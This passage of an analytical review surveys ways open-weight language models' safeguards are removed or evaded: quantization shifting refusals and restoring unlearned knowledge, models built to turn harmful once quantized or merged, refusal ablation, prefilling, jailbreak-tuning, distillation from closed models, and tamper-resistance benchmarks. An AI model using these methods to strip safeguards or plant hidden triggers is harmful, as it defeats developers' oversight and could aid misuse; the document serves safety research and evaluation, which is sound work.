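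Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. The quantized model is W + E, where E = Q(W) − W is the rounding error. Kaya built other models with errors of equal size by shuffling the entries of E or replacing them with random numbers. These models shifted in both directions, and their average shift was close to zero. Scaling the real error had a more consistent effect. Llama was already 5.8 points less compliant with half the error (W + ½E). With the error reversed (W − E), the estimates for both models changed sign, though neither reversal was significant by itself.

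Whether quantization shifts a model's behavior seems to depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs between formats. Q4_K_M did not shift Qwen2.5-3B or Llama 3.2 3B, but another format with the same number of bits per weight did shift Qwen. Different rounding errors may also explain why Kaya's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B behaved like the original while Kadadekar's had a refusal rate 23 points lower, although Kaya and Kadadekar also used different prompts.

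Kaya measured small effects in small models. The size of the shift for Qwen is uncertain, since Kaya's own labels put it at 19.4 points rather than 6.2, with a wide margin of error. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the rate significantly, even though the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts with prefilled answers. Finding one request that only the quantized model answers is therefore very weak evidence that quantization changed the overall rate.

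These studies don't show that 4-bit quantization is harmless or that it strips refusals. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) likewise calls earlier results on quantization after training inconclusive, and *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) found that the effects depend on the model. A developer's refusal rate for the full-precision model is a reasonable estimate of the rate for a 4-bit copy, but it is sometimes far off.

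### Models built to misbehave once rounded

An attacker can also cause rounding errors deliberately, because many different full-precision models round to the same quantized one, just as 0.12 and 0.09 both round to 0.1. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, showed that a full-precision model can behave well while the quantized model it rounds to behaves badly. The attacker publishes the well-behaved version, and a user who quantizes it to save memory unknowingly produces the badly behaved one.

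In one test, an altered version of the coding model StarCoder-3b wrote code without the targeted security flaws 82.6% of the time in full precision, compared with 70.5% for the original. After quantization to 8 bits, the altered version did so only 2.8% of the time. In another test, a Gemma model mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of its answers before quantization and in up to 74.7% afterwards. General test scores changed much less, so neither model would have stood out on a public leaderboard. Using the finer 8-bit grid did not prevent these changes in behavior, although it had preserved unlearning in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

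Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can exploit GGUF's main formats with only a rough estimate of where the grid boundaries will be. These formats had looked harder to exploit because the software adjusts the grid to fit the weights, so an attacker can't work out the boundaries exactly. Across three models and nine GGUF formats, the attack produced gaps of up to 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantized versions. In their scenario, a well-meaning volunteer quantizes the model and shares the result with everyone else. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops the attack further, also assuming that the attacker has no control over the model after uploading it.

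Adding a little random noise to the weights before rounding stopped the attack on one model, Phi-2. Its 8-bit version then wrote secure code 97.5% of the time, up from 18.5%, with no loss on the benchmarks. Ten times as much noise ruined its ability to program. Egashira and colleagues warn that the noise could have side effects that benchmarks don't detect, and recommend testing the quantized version directly.

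### Pruning and low-rank removal

Quantization already prunes a model slightly. In the 4-bit example with a largest weight of 200, every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. Deliberate pruning goes further. Someone trying to save memory would remove the weights that contribute least to the model's general ability, while an attacker would look for weights that contribute a lot to refusal and little to anything else.

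Low-rank removal subtracts a low-rank matrix from a weight matrix, whereas LoRA adds one. Refusal ablation is the smallest case, since it subtracts r(rᵀW) from a weight matrix W, and this product of a column and a row has rank one. Anyone who counts refusal ablation as tampering when it is written into the weights already counts one kind of low-rank removal as tampering. But people also use low-rank methods to compress models, by keeping the largest components of a matrix and dropping the rest. If a safeguard depends on small components, compression could remove it by accident, much as quantization erases small updates by rounding weights to a coarse grid.

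Casper and colleagues list pruning and low-rank modification among the changes known to impair safety, citing Wei and colleagues' *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) for both. Ordinary pruning for efficiency should be tested with the kind of before-and-after comparison that Kadadekar and Kaya made for quantization, because an attack that selects weights to damage safety is weak evidence of what happens when a user prunes without that aim.

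### Merging

The simplest merge takes a weighted average of two models with the same architecture:

θ_merged = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports merges of every pair from a pool of five specialized models, all derived from safety-trained ones. Without a jailbreak, the merged models complied with almost no harmful requests, as one might expect when both models in a pair refuse them.

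Averaging the weights of safe models doesn't guarantee a safe model, because a model's behaviour isn't a simple sum of its weights. For example, if two quantities in a model, x and y, cause harm in proportion to x · y, then a model with (1, 0) and a model with (0, 1) are both harmless. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which does some harm because the product is 0.25. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can cause a similar effect deliberately. In experiments covering nine models and four merging methods, the altered models refused harmful requests before merging, but up to 85.4% of responses were harmful afterwards. The person who merges such models may have tested each one carefully and found nothing wrong.

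Merging can also weaken safeguards without an attacker. Casper and colleagues cite Hammoud and colleagues (2024) on this. For example, some people merge a chat model with its base model to make the chat model's stated confidence more accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports results for a range of these mixtures, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores on a test of toxic output worsened to about the level of the base models, while scores on hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat, at 60% to 62% for Qwen.

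The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk because the base model is already public, and that any mixture is at least as safe as the base model alone. The first claim is reasonable where the developer has published the base model, but the second doesn't follow. A base model is often poor at following instructions, and a mixture could combine the chat model's helpfulness with the base model's weaker refusals. A toxicity test and a multiple-choice exam wouldn't detect that.

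A closely related operation deliberately removes safety training. The difference in weights, θ_safe − θ_base, is what the training changed. A developer can add this difference to a model to make it safer, and anyone else can subtract it again, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

### Does intent belong in the definition?

*Fast Unlearning at Scale* calls quantization "one of the easiest attacks on unlearning" because it takes no training or special prompts. But most people who quantize a model only want to run it on a laptop, and it seems odd to call them tamperers. Including intent to harm in the definition would exclude them, and it would fit how the law usually separates sabotage from carelessness.

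Casper and colleagues describe tamper-resistant safeguards as a response to "malicious or negligent downstream use". But somebody who quantizes a model with the default settings is neither malicious nor, by current standards, negligent. A definition of tampering limited to malicious or negligent use would leave out what is probably the most common change.

It is also hard to decide whose intent counts. In the attacks by Egashira and colleagues, the attacker finishes before uploading the model, and an innocent person later quantizes it. If we judged by motive, the quantization that releases the harmful behaviour would count as maintenance. A tester who receives only the quantized file can't tell whether its maker was careless, unlucky or hostile, and the file is equally dangerous in each case.

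Defining tampering by its effect avoids the question of motive but produces odd results here. One 4-bit format would count as tampering with Qwen2.5-3B but not with Llama 3.2 3B, which it made more cautious. Another format, Q4_K_M, would not count as tampering with either model. People would not know whether they had tampered with a model until they tested it. It makes more sense to include the operation among the changes to test, whoever performs it, and report what it did.

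Motive still affects how a tester should search. As with fine-tuning, an ordinary user needs to know how the common choices behave, while an attacker can try many and keep the worst. For Qwen2.5-3B, the worst of Kaya's working builds raised harmful continuations by 8 points. That is hardly worth an attacker's time, since, as Kaya notes, anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. For refusals, then, the main reason to test quantization is to protect people who mean no harm. But for unlearning, a few minutes of quantization can restore most of what a developer spent weeks removing, and that should count against a claim of tamper resistance at even the smallest attack budget.

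Developers can do a lot to help well-meaning users. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds a term to the quantization procedure that keeps the result close to the safety-trained model and away from the one without safety training. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to repair a model whose safeguards fine-tuning has weakened. The repair took 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion parameters. A developer could also publish a 4-bit version alongside the original and test both. Most users would probably be glad to download it, but someone who wants the unlearned knowledge back will quantize the full-precision file themselves.

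## Does supplying knowledge that the model lacks count as tampering?

Quantization can restore only knowledge that an unlearned model still contains. An attacker who wants a model to use material it never learned has to supply it by training the model on new text, putting documents into its context, or pairing it with another model. Of these methods, only training changes the released weights.

### Unlocking and adding

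A harmful answer helps an attacker only if the model agrees to answer and gets the content right:

P(useful answer) = P(answers) × P(correct | answers)

Refusal training lowers how often a model answers harmful requests, while filtering the training data lowers how often its answers are correct. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two models each answer 2% of harmful requests. The model with only refusal training gives correct answers 80% of the time when it answers, and the one with filtered data 5%. Refusal ablation or prefilling then raises the share of requests they answer to 95%. The model with only refusal training now answers 76% of requests correctly, and the filtered model fewer than 5%.

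The threat surface, or the changes an attacker might make, therefore depends on the safeguard. If the safeguard is refusal, easy changes to activations, decoding and templates matter most. If the model lacks the knowledge, those changes should achieve little, and the data and documents the attacker supplies matter more.

Filters on training data miss some hazardous material, so it can be hard to tell whether someone is unlocking knowledge a model already has or adding knowledge it lacks. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* covers biological models whose developers had left hazardous data out of training. Simple classifiers could still detect some dual-use signals in the models' internal representations, without retraining the models.

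The two factors are easy to confuse in the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills. Two weeks later, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that prefilling raised the share of harmful requests the model helped with from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%, and that the attack worked for cyberattacks as well as for chemical and biological ones. The refusals therefore fail under prefilling, but that rate measures only the first factor and is little evidence of whether Moonshot's filter worked.

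### Keeping biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data makes a model hard to tamper with. They used a language model to compile a list of terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of documents were not flagged. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Running it took 0.83% of the computing used to train the model.

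O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier, but only in the final phase. A crude word list therefore removed most of the knowledge that both filtered models lack, along with some harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to remove less harmless text.

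Measuring the filtered models' lack of knowledge was harder than O'Brien and colleagues expected. On WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that the makers of TAR also used, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50%. O'Brien's team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not drop noticeably.

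The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on dual-use biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking did. Circuit breaking is a form of training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models no hazardous biology.

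O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models' activations directly, which is a good test of whether an attack that unlocks knowledge works on a model that lacks it. The attack raised the filtered models' scores when they saw all four options together, but not when they rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests, which seems the most likely explanation.

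The published fine-tuning curves average four runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with adapters. This could hide poor results against one method, as a similar average once hid how badly TAR did against adapters. O'Brien and colleagues accept that stronger attacks probably exist. One candidate is the rescaling by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, which sped up the fine-tuning of a filtered model of the same size.

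O'Brien and colleagues also tried to plant wrong beliefs in models, rather than only leaving them ignorant. They had an AI model rewrite the biology documents with false content and added these to the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. Perhaps even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

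### What it costs to put the knowledge back

For an attacker, 305 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.06% of the model's training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. They read the original paper's figure of 17 hours on two chips as the total for all four runs, which makes one run about $50. If each run took 17 hours, one would cost about $170, still a small sum.

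O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is not much of an obstacle, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect the data to be the bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they are only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Anyone who claims that a model resists 10,000 steps is therefore assuming that the attacker already has the right text. An attacker without it may never run that many steps, but if the text is available ready-made, the only expense is computing.

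Filtering looks much weaker for specialised biological models, where the data are often public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text, and left out all viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, with little harm elsewhere. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

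The skill needed is also falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how a person with no expertise in biology used an AI coding agent to undo a similar filter in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, in one weekend. GovAI thinks the risk from this is most likely low, because other public models already do better than the modified Evo 2. But a budget based on an expert attacker, or one that treats expertise as a major constraint, may be out of date.

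Later studies have tried to make filtering last longer in language models, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

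The figure of 7,000 compares two ways of training a model from scratch. It doesn't measure an attacker's extra work, because an attacker starts with a finished model and fine-tunes it on medicine. That attack needed 13 times as many tokens against the model with token filtering as against one treated with the unlearning method RMU. Against the model with document filtering, it needed only 1.5 times as many as against the RMU model.

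*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Their largest model needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone.

The absolute numbers are tiny, though, and differ wildly from those in *Deep Ignorance*.

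| Model | What recovery meant | What recovery took |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters, filtering | Answering questions on hazardous biology | Resisted for up to 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtering | Predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtering and suppression | The same | 2.09 million tokens |
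| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters, filtering | Predicting viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model | 12 to 20 hours on one chip |

The two filtered language models differ by a factor of about 3,000 in how many tokens of fine-tuning they resist. They also differ in size, subject and training, but the definition of recovery probably matters a great deal. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers before it learns much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest the same. They kept fine-tuning the suppressed model long after it predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, and it still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. The number of tokens a model resists therefore means very little without knowing what the testers counted as failure.

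### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, some of its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools, which few real attackers could match.

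The researchers began by rewarding the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. For biology, they trained the model to browse the web while it worked on expert questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a practice system, and gave it a terminal and a browser.

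Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help with known threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with browsing. The training barely improved its cybersecurity performance, and no model got through a simulated network without hints. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance the frontier much, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

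The comparison was cautious in one respect, because the rival open models were not fine-tuned, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. Training the model in the subject contributed less, even though the team was well funded and had expert data. Neither step could help much in cybersecurity, because the original model had not refused the test tasks and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

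The study is less informative about adding knowledge to the weights. OpenAI had filtered hazardous content out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not halved. Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering, but it is weak evidence against thorough filtering, since half of a large collection probably still covers most of the facts. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology, but they concede that putting the removed documents back might make it more capable than their own method did. They didn't try this, so their worst case left out the most direct way to restore what the filter had removed.

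The comparison with o3 is also out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. SecureBio found that a pre-release OpenAI model outscored every human expert who had taken its virology troubleshooting test, which Wallace and colleagues had also used. These models are closed, but open ones have advanced too, as GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits shows. "Weaker than o3" was a reassuring result in 2025, but it doesn't show how dangerous an attacker could make an open model from late 2026. Wallace and colleagues anticipated part of this, warning that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a big step.

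### Documents, tools and other models

Browsing can help because a model can use a fact it hasn't learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, but those with circuit breaking did not, even when the answer was in the text. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

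The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that a filtered model can understand a text it is given, but not that it could assemble a working plan from dozens of papers, some of them wrong. Larger models are surely better at that than these were, but it is an open question how much their missing background knowledge would hold them back.

A tool can give a model an ability it lacks, just as a document can give it a fact. A language model that can't predict how a protein will behave may be able to run a program that can. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may increasingly find alternatives to restricted biological tools, or approximate them using published papers and open-source software.

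The missing knowledge can also come from another model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training open models on a closed model's harmless answers narrowed the gap between them on chemical weapons tasks by about 40%. The closed model's safeguards never failed, since each answer was harmless by itself. Stronger closed models produced larger gains, so advances in frontier closed models can make existing open models more dangerous. The paper also cites Jones and colleagues, who showed that people can use two models together for malicious tasks that neither can complete alone.

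This kind of training, distillation, is therefore hard to classify. If the released model is the student, its weights change, and the attack is fine-tuning with an unusual source of data. If the released model is the teacher, nobody alters it, and the danger ends up in the student. When two models are used together without training, neither changes.

### A use of the model or a change to it

There are good reasons to exclude retrieval, tools and combined models from the definition of tampering. They leave the released model's weights, activations and template as the developer made them. The safeguard also still does what it was built to do, since a model that never learned some virology still lacks that knowledge after reading one abstract. A developer can list the ways to alter a model file, but not everything a person might read or install alongside it. O'Brien and colleagues point out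 that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, the attacker could search for it without the model, so the model probably adds little.

The reply is that people rarely care about a model's ignorance for its own sake. They care about what an attacker ends up able to do, and attackers have search engines. The useful quantity is then a difference:

uplift = (what the attacker achieves with the model and other resources) − (what the attacker achieves with the other resources alone)

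Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice succeeds at some harmful task 20% of the time with a search engine, 45% with a search engine and a filtered model, and 50% with a search engine and an unfiltered model. The filtered model's uplift is 25 percentage points, only 5 fewer than the unfiltered model's. Yet the filtered model might score at chance on a knowledge exam without documents, and a reader of that result could conclude that the filter had removed nearly all the danger.

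O'Brien and colleagues' point about search implies that the step from 20% to 45% would be much smaller in reality. That may be true when a single document contains the answer. It is less convincing when the attacker has to understand technical papers, choose between them and work out why an experiment failed, since these are the tasks where a patient and knowledgeable assistant helps most. The studies of filtering and gpt-oss described here can't settle this, because they measured how well models answered questions rather than what people achieved using the models.

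Both sides are right, but about different claims. One claim is that the model lacks the knowledge and that restoring it takes at least a certain amount of training. Pasting a textbook into the prompt doesn't refute this, because the model itself hasn't changed. The other claim is that the model is safe to release because it lacks the knowledge. The textbook does count against this claim, whether or not anyone calls it tampering, because people can give the released model a textbook. Training the model on the same textbook changes the weights, so it counts against both claims.

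A developer who wants to defend the broader claim could add a safeguard such as circuit breaking, so that the model handles dangerous documents badly when someone supplies them. But that makes the model less useful to biologists who need help reading the same papers, and the developer is again relying on a safeguard that fine-tuning on Wikipedia can undo.

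## What do benchmarks and developers' own tests leave out?

No benchmark includes all of these changes. Four research groups have built suites of attacks that change the model itself. Hossain and colleagues made TamperBench, Dahlgren and Muhamed made TamperTest, and Che and colleagues assembled a suite to study unlearning and refusal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more dangerous a model becomes once its safeguards are gone. HarmBench, which supplied many of the harmful requests in earlier experiments, is also a testing framework, but Hossain and colleagues point out that it covers only attacks through prompts.

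| Kind of change | TamperBench | TamperTest | Safety Gap Toolkit | Che and colleagues | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adapters (LoRA) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refusal ablation | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Perturbed embeddings or activations | Embeddings | No | No | Both | No |
| Pruning | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Merging | No | No | No | No | No |
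| Lower precision | No | No | No | No | No |
| Decoding rule | No | No | No | No | No |
| Prefilling | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chat template | Only as a training setting | No | No | No | No |
| Tokenizer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Adversarial prompts | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The empty rows are more likely due to what the researchers thought of as tampering, which was mostly fine-tuning, than to limits on computing. TamperBench's main comparison took 6,720 training runs, with 21 models, eight fine-tuning attacks and 40 trials for each pairing. Prefilling an answer, raising the temperature or rounding a model to 4 bits requires no training.

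### How TamperBench looks for the worst case

The 21 models in TamperBench's main comparison have up to 8 billion parameters, and five of them are versions of Llama 3 8B with a built-in defence. The eight fine-tuning attacks differ mainly in their training data:

- Two train on harmless passages from books, one with full fine-tuning and one with an adapter.
- Two train on harmful requests and answers, again one of each.
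- One trains on harmful data translated into French.
- Three are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which adds a trigger, a pretext or a change of style to the harmful training examples.

The ninth is an embedding attack, much like those by Schwinn and colleagues.

Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack, varying the learning rate, number of steps, chat template and other settings. Among trials that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%, every model's worst StrongREJECT score was above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller searches on bigger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so the bigger models were no better protected.

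The most effective attack was usually the form of jailbreak-tuning that gives each harmful request an educational pretext, which had the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 when it trained an adapter. Even the weakest of the harmful fine-tuning attacks averaged 0.76, so an attacker gains little from choosing well among them.

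The true worst-case harmfulness is probably higher. The search maximizes harmfulness and applies the 10% limit only afterwards, so it can use many of its 40 trials on settings that damage the model too much to count. The amount of training data also matters. In a side experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the highest harmfulness scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. The main comparison used 1,350 examples throughout.

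A lower score doesn't always mean a better safeguard. After the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the small model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. A developer could present this lower score as tamper resistance even though the model would be no harder to tamper with.

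### An attack that got only one try

The embedding attack did comparatively little to the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This doesn't show that changes to activations are a minor threat, because the embedding and fine-tuning attacks weren't tested equally. Hossain and colleagues reported the best of 40 settings for the fine-tuning attacks but ran the embedding attack at a single fixed setting, taken from earlier work, because each run took about seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

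As a hypothetical example, if one setting in ten worked, a single try would succeed 10% of the time, while at least one of 40 independent tries would succeed 98.5% of the time. The embedding attack could therefore look much weaker than the fine-tuning attack even if a typical setting worked equally well for both. With the computing used for 40 fine-tuning trials, the researchers could have tried about five embedding settings, which would have been a fairer test.

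Even a thorough search would cover only one way of changing activations. The embedding attack adds vectors only at the model's input, while refusal ablation acts inside the model. Ablation made undefended Llama models of the same size answer most harmful requests. A mild result for the embedding attack can't be used to predict how a model would respond to ablation.

### The same defence against a weak attack and a strong one

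Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and added each to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Most made little difference. On Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven changed the average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04.

Several of these defences were designed to resist weaker attackers, so the team also designed a weaker attack. It trains an adapter for at most 64 steps, and only 2% of the training data is harmful. Someone might dilute the data like this to get past a commercial fine-tuning service's checks, but a person who already has the weights has no reason to do so.

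The researchers then tuned two defences against the weaker attack. One was Booster, which adds a term to the developer's training loss that limits how much the model can learn from a single step of harmful fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, tuning cut Booster's harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the Llama 3 8B base model, the score fell less, from 0.56 to 0.41. The other defence, a version of TAR, improved from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

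Every tuned and default version of both defences scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength adapter attack. A developer who tested only the weak attack could truthfully publish the score of 0.07. That score would be useful to a company that limits its customers' fine-tuning, but the relevant figure for an open-weight release is 0.82 or more.

In five of six cases, tuning a defence did reduce the model's loss of general ability. With Booster on Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, the loss fell from 14 points on MMLU-Pro to 8. Poor default settings therefore explain some of the damage that defences do to a model, but not their failure against a strong attack.

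### What a 10% limit on lost ability lets through

TamperBench needs a utility constraint because the most harmful version of a model may have lost much of its general ability. When Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B without limiting the loss of general ability, it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before tampering and not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options.

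To save computing, the team used 560 of the test's questions, which makes the constraint less precise. For a model that scores 45%, the limit is a drop of 4.5 points, while the standard error of a score on 560 questions is about 2 points. An attack near the limit can therefore pass or fail partly by luck, although using the same questions before and after the attack removes some of this noise.

A model can also keep its MMLU-Pro score and lose other abilities. Hossain and colleagues defend the choice of test by showing that when MMLU-Pro falls by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions also fall by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. This is evidence that the constraint excludes broken models, but showing that the models which pass are intact would require looking at the cases where the MMLU-Pro score held steady. Changes in MMLU-Pro scores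 were also unrelated to changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of skills for biology research that is arguably more relevant to someone worried about biological weapons.

The limit is also relative to the defended model's own score, so if the defence has already damaged the model, an attacked version needs a lower score to pass. The published TAR model scores 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended one, and an attacked version passes if it scores at least about 16%. Two of the rebuilt defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, left Llama models with 7% to 9%, below what random guessing would score, so the limit no longer checks anything useful for those models. A fixed floor, such as 90% of the undefended model's score, would show that the defence had failed to keep the model useful.

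Part of TAR's low score comes from the test's grading method. The TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses, and the software counted these as wrong. When another language model graded the answers by their content, the score rose to 24%, still far below the undefended model's.

The harm score also depends on the grader. With a small grading model that runs locally, TAR averaged 0.41 after malicious attacks, 0.35 lower than the undefended model's 0.76. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, TAR's worst score was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. The gaps differ partly because the first compares averages and the second uses the worst case, which is the better guide when an attacker can choose among the attacks.

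### TamperTest scores the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed object that most tests look at a model only before and after an attack. A safeguard that holds for 400 training steps and then collapses is better than one that fails at step 50, but a test at step 500 can't distinguish them. TamperTest therefore measures the model every 100 steps and calculates

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt,

which they call the tamper resistance integral. S(t) is safety after t steps, defined as the share of questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong. C(t) is capability, the average accuracy on three general tests. T is the length of the attack, 500 steps in the published runs. Since the published scores lie between 0 and 1, they must be averages over the run, meaning the integral divided by T.

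Suppose two models are scored over a 500-step run by multiplying capability by safety. Both keep a capability of 0.6, and their safety drops from 0.75 to 0.30 when the safeguard fails. If the first model's safeguard fails at step 400, its average score is 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30), or about 0.40. If the second's fails at step 50, its average is 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.30), or about 0.21. Both end at 0.18, so only the average over the run shows that the first safeguard lasted longer.

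An attacker's success, however, depends on their own budget rather than on an average. One who can run 500 steps gets the same unsafe model in both cases, while one who can run only 300 succeeds against the second model and fails against the first. The full curve of safety and capability over time lets a reader look up the result for any attack budget. The integral reduces that curve to one number, so a reader can't recover those results from it.

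Multiplying safety by capability can also give very different models nearly the same score. A useless model that guesses at every four-option question scores about 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for capability, which gives 0.19. A capable and dangerous model that answers 70% of the hazardous biology questions correctly and scores 65% on the general tests gets 0.30 × 0.65, or 0.195. Dahlgren and Muhamed also plot safety and capability separately, which avoids the problem.

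Their ranking of eleven models shows the effect. Phi-3-Mini, which has no tamper defence, came first with 0.358, and a Llama 3 8B model with TAR came last. The paper gives the TAR model's score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another, but either would put it last. The TAR model's safety score averaged 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would get around 25%, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers, as it sometimes did in TamperBench. Its capability score averaged 0.144.

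Latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's activations during training, scored 0.321, and the undefended baseline scored 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed call this an improvement, but a gap of 0.005 is too small to support any conclusion when each test had only 100 questions. The comparison also used different models, Llama 3 with the defence and Llama 3.1 without it.

### Measuring the gap that a safeguard leaves

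Dombrowski and colleagues ask how much danger a safeguard was holding back. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge × share of dangerous requests it complies with,

and call the increase after someone removes the safeguards the "safety gap". This is the same kind of product as the chance of a useful answer in the last section.

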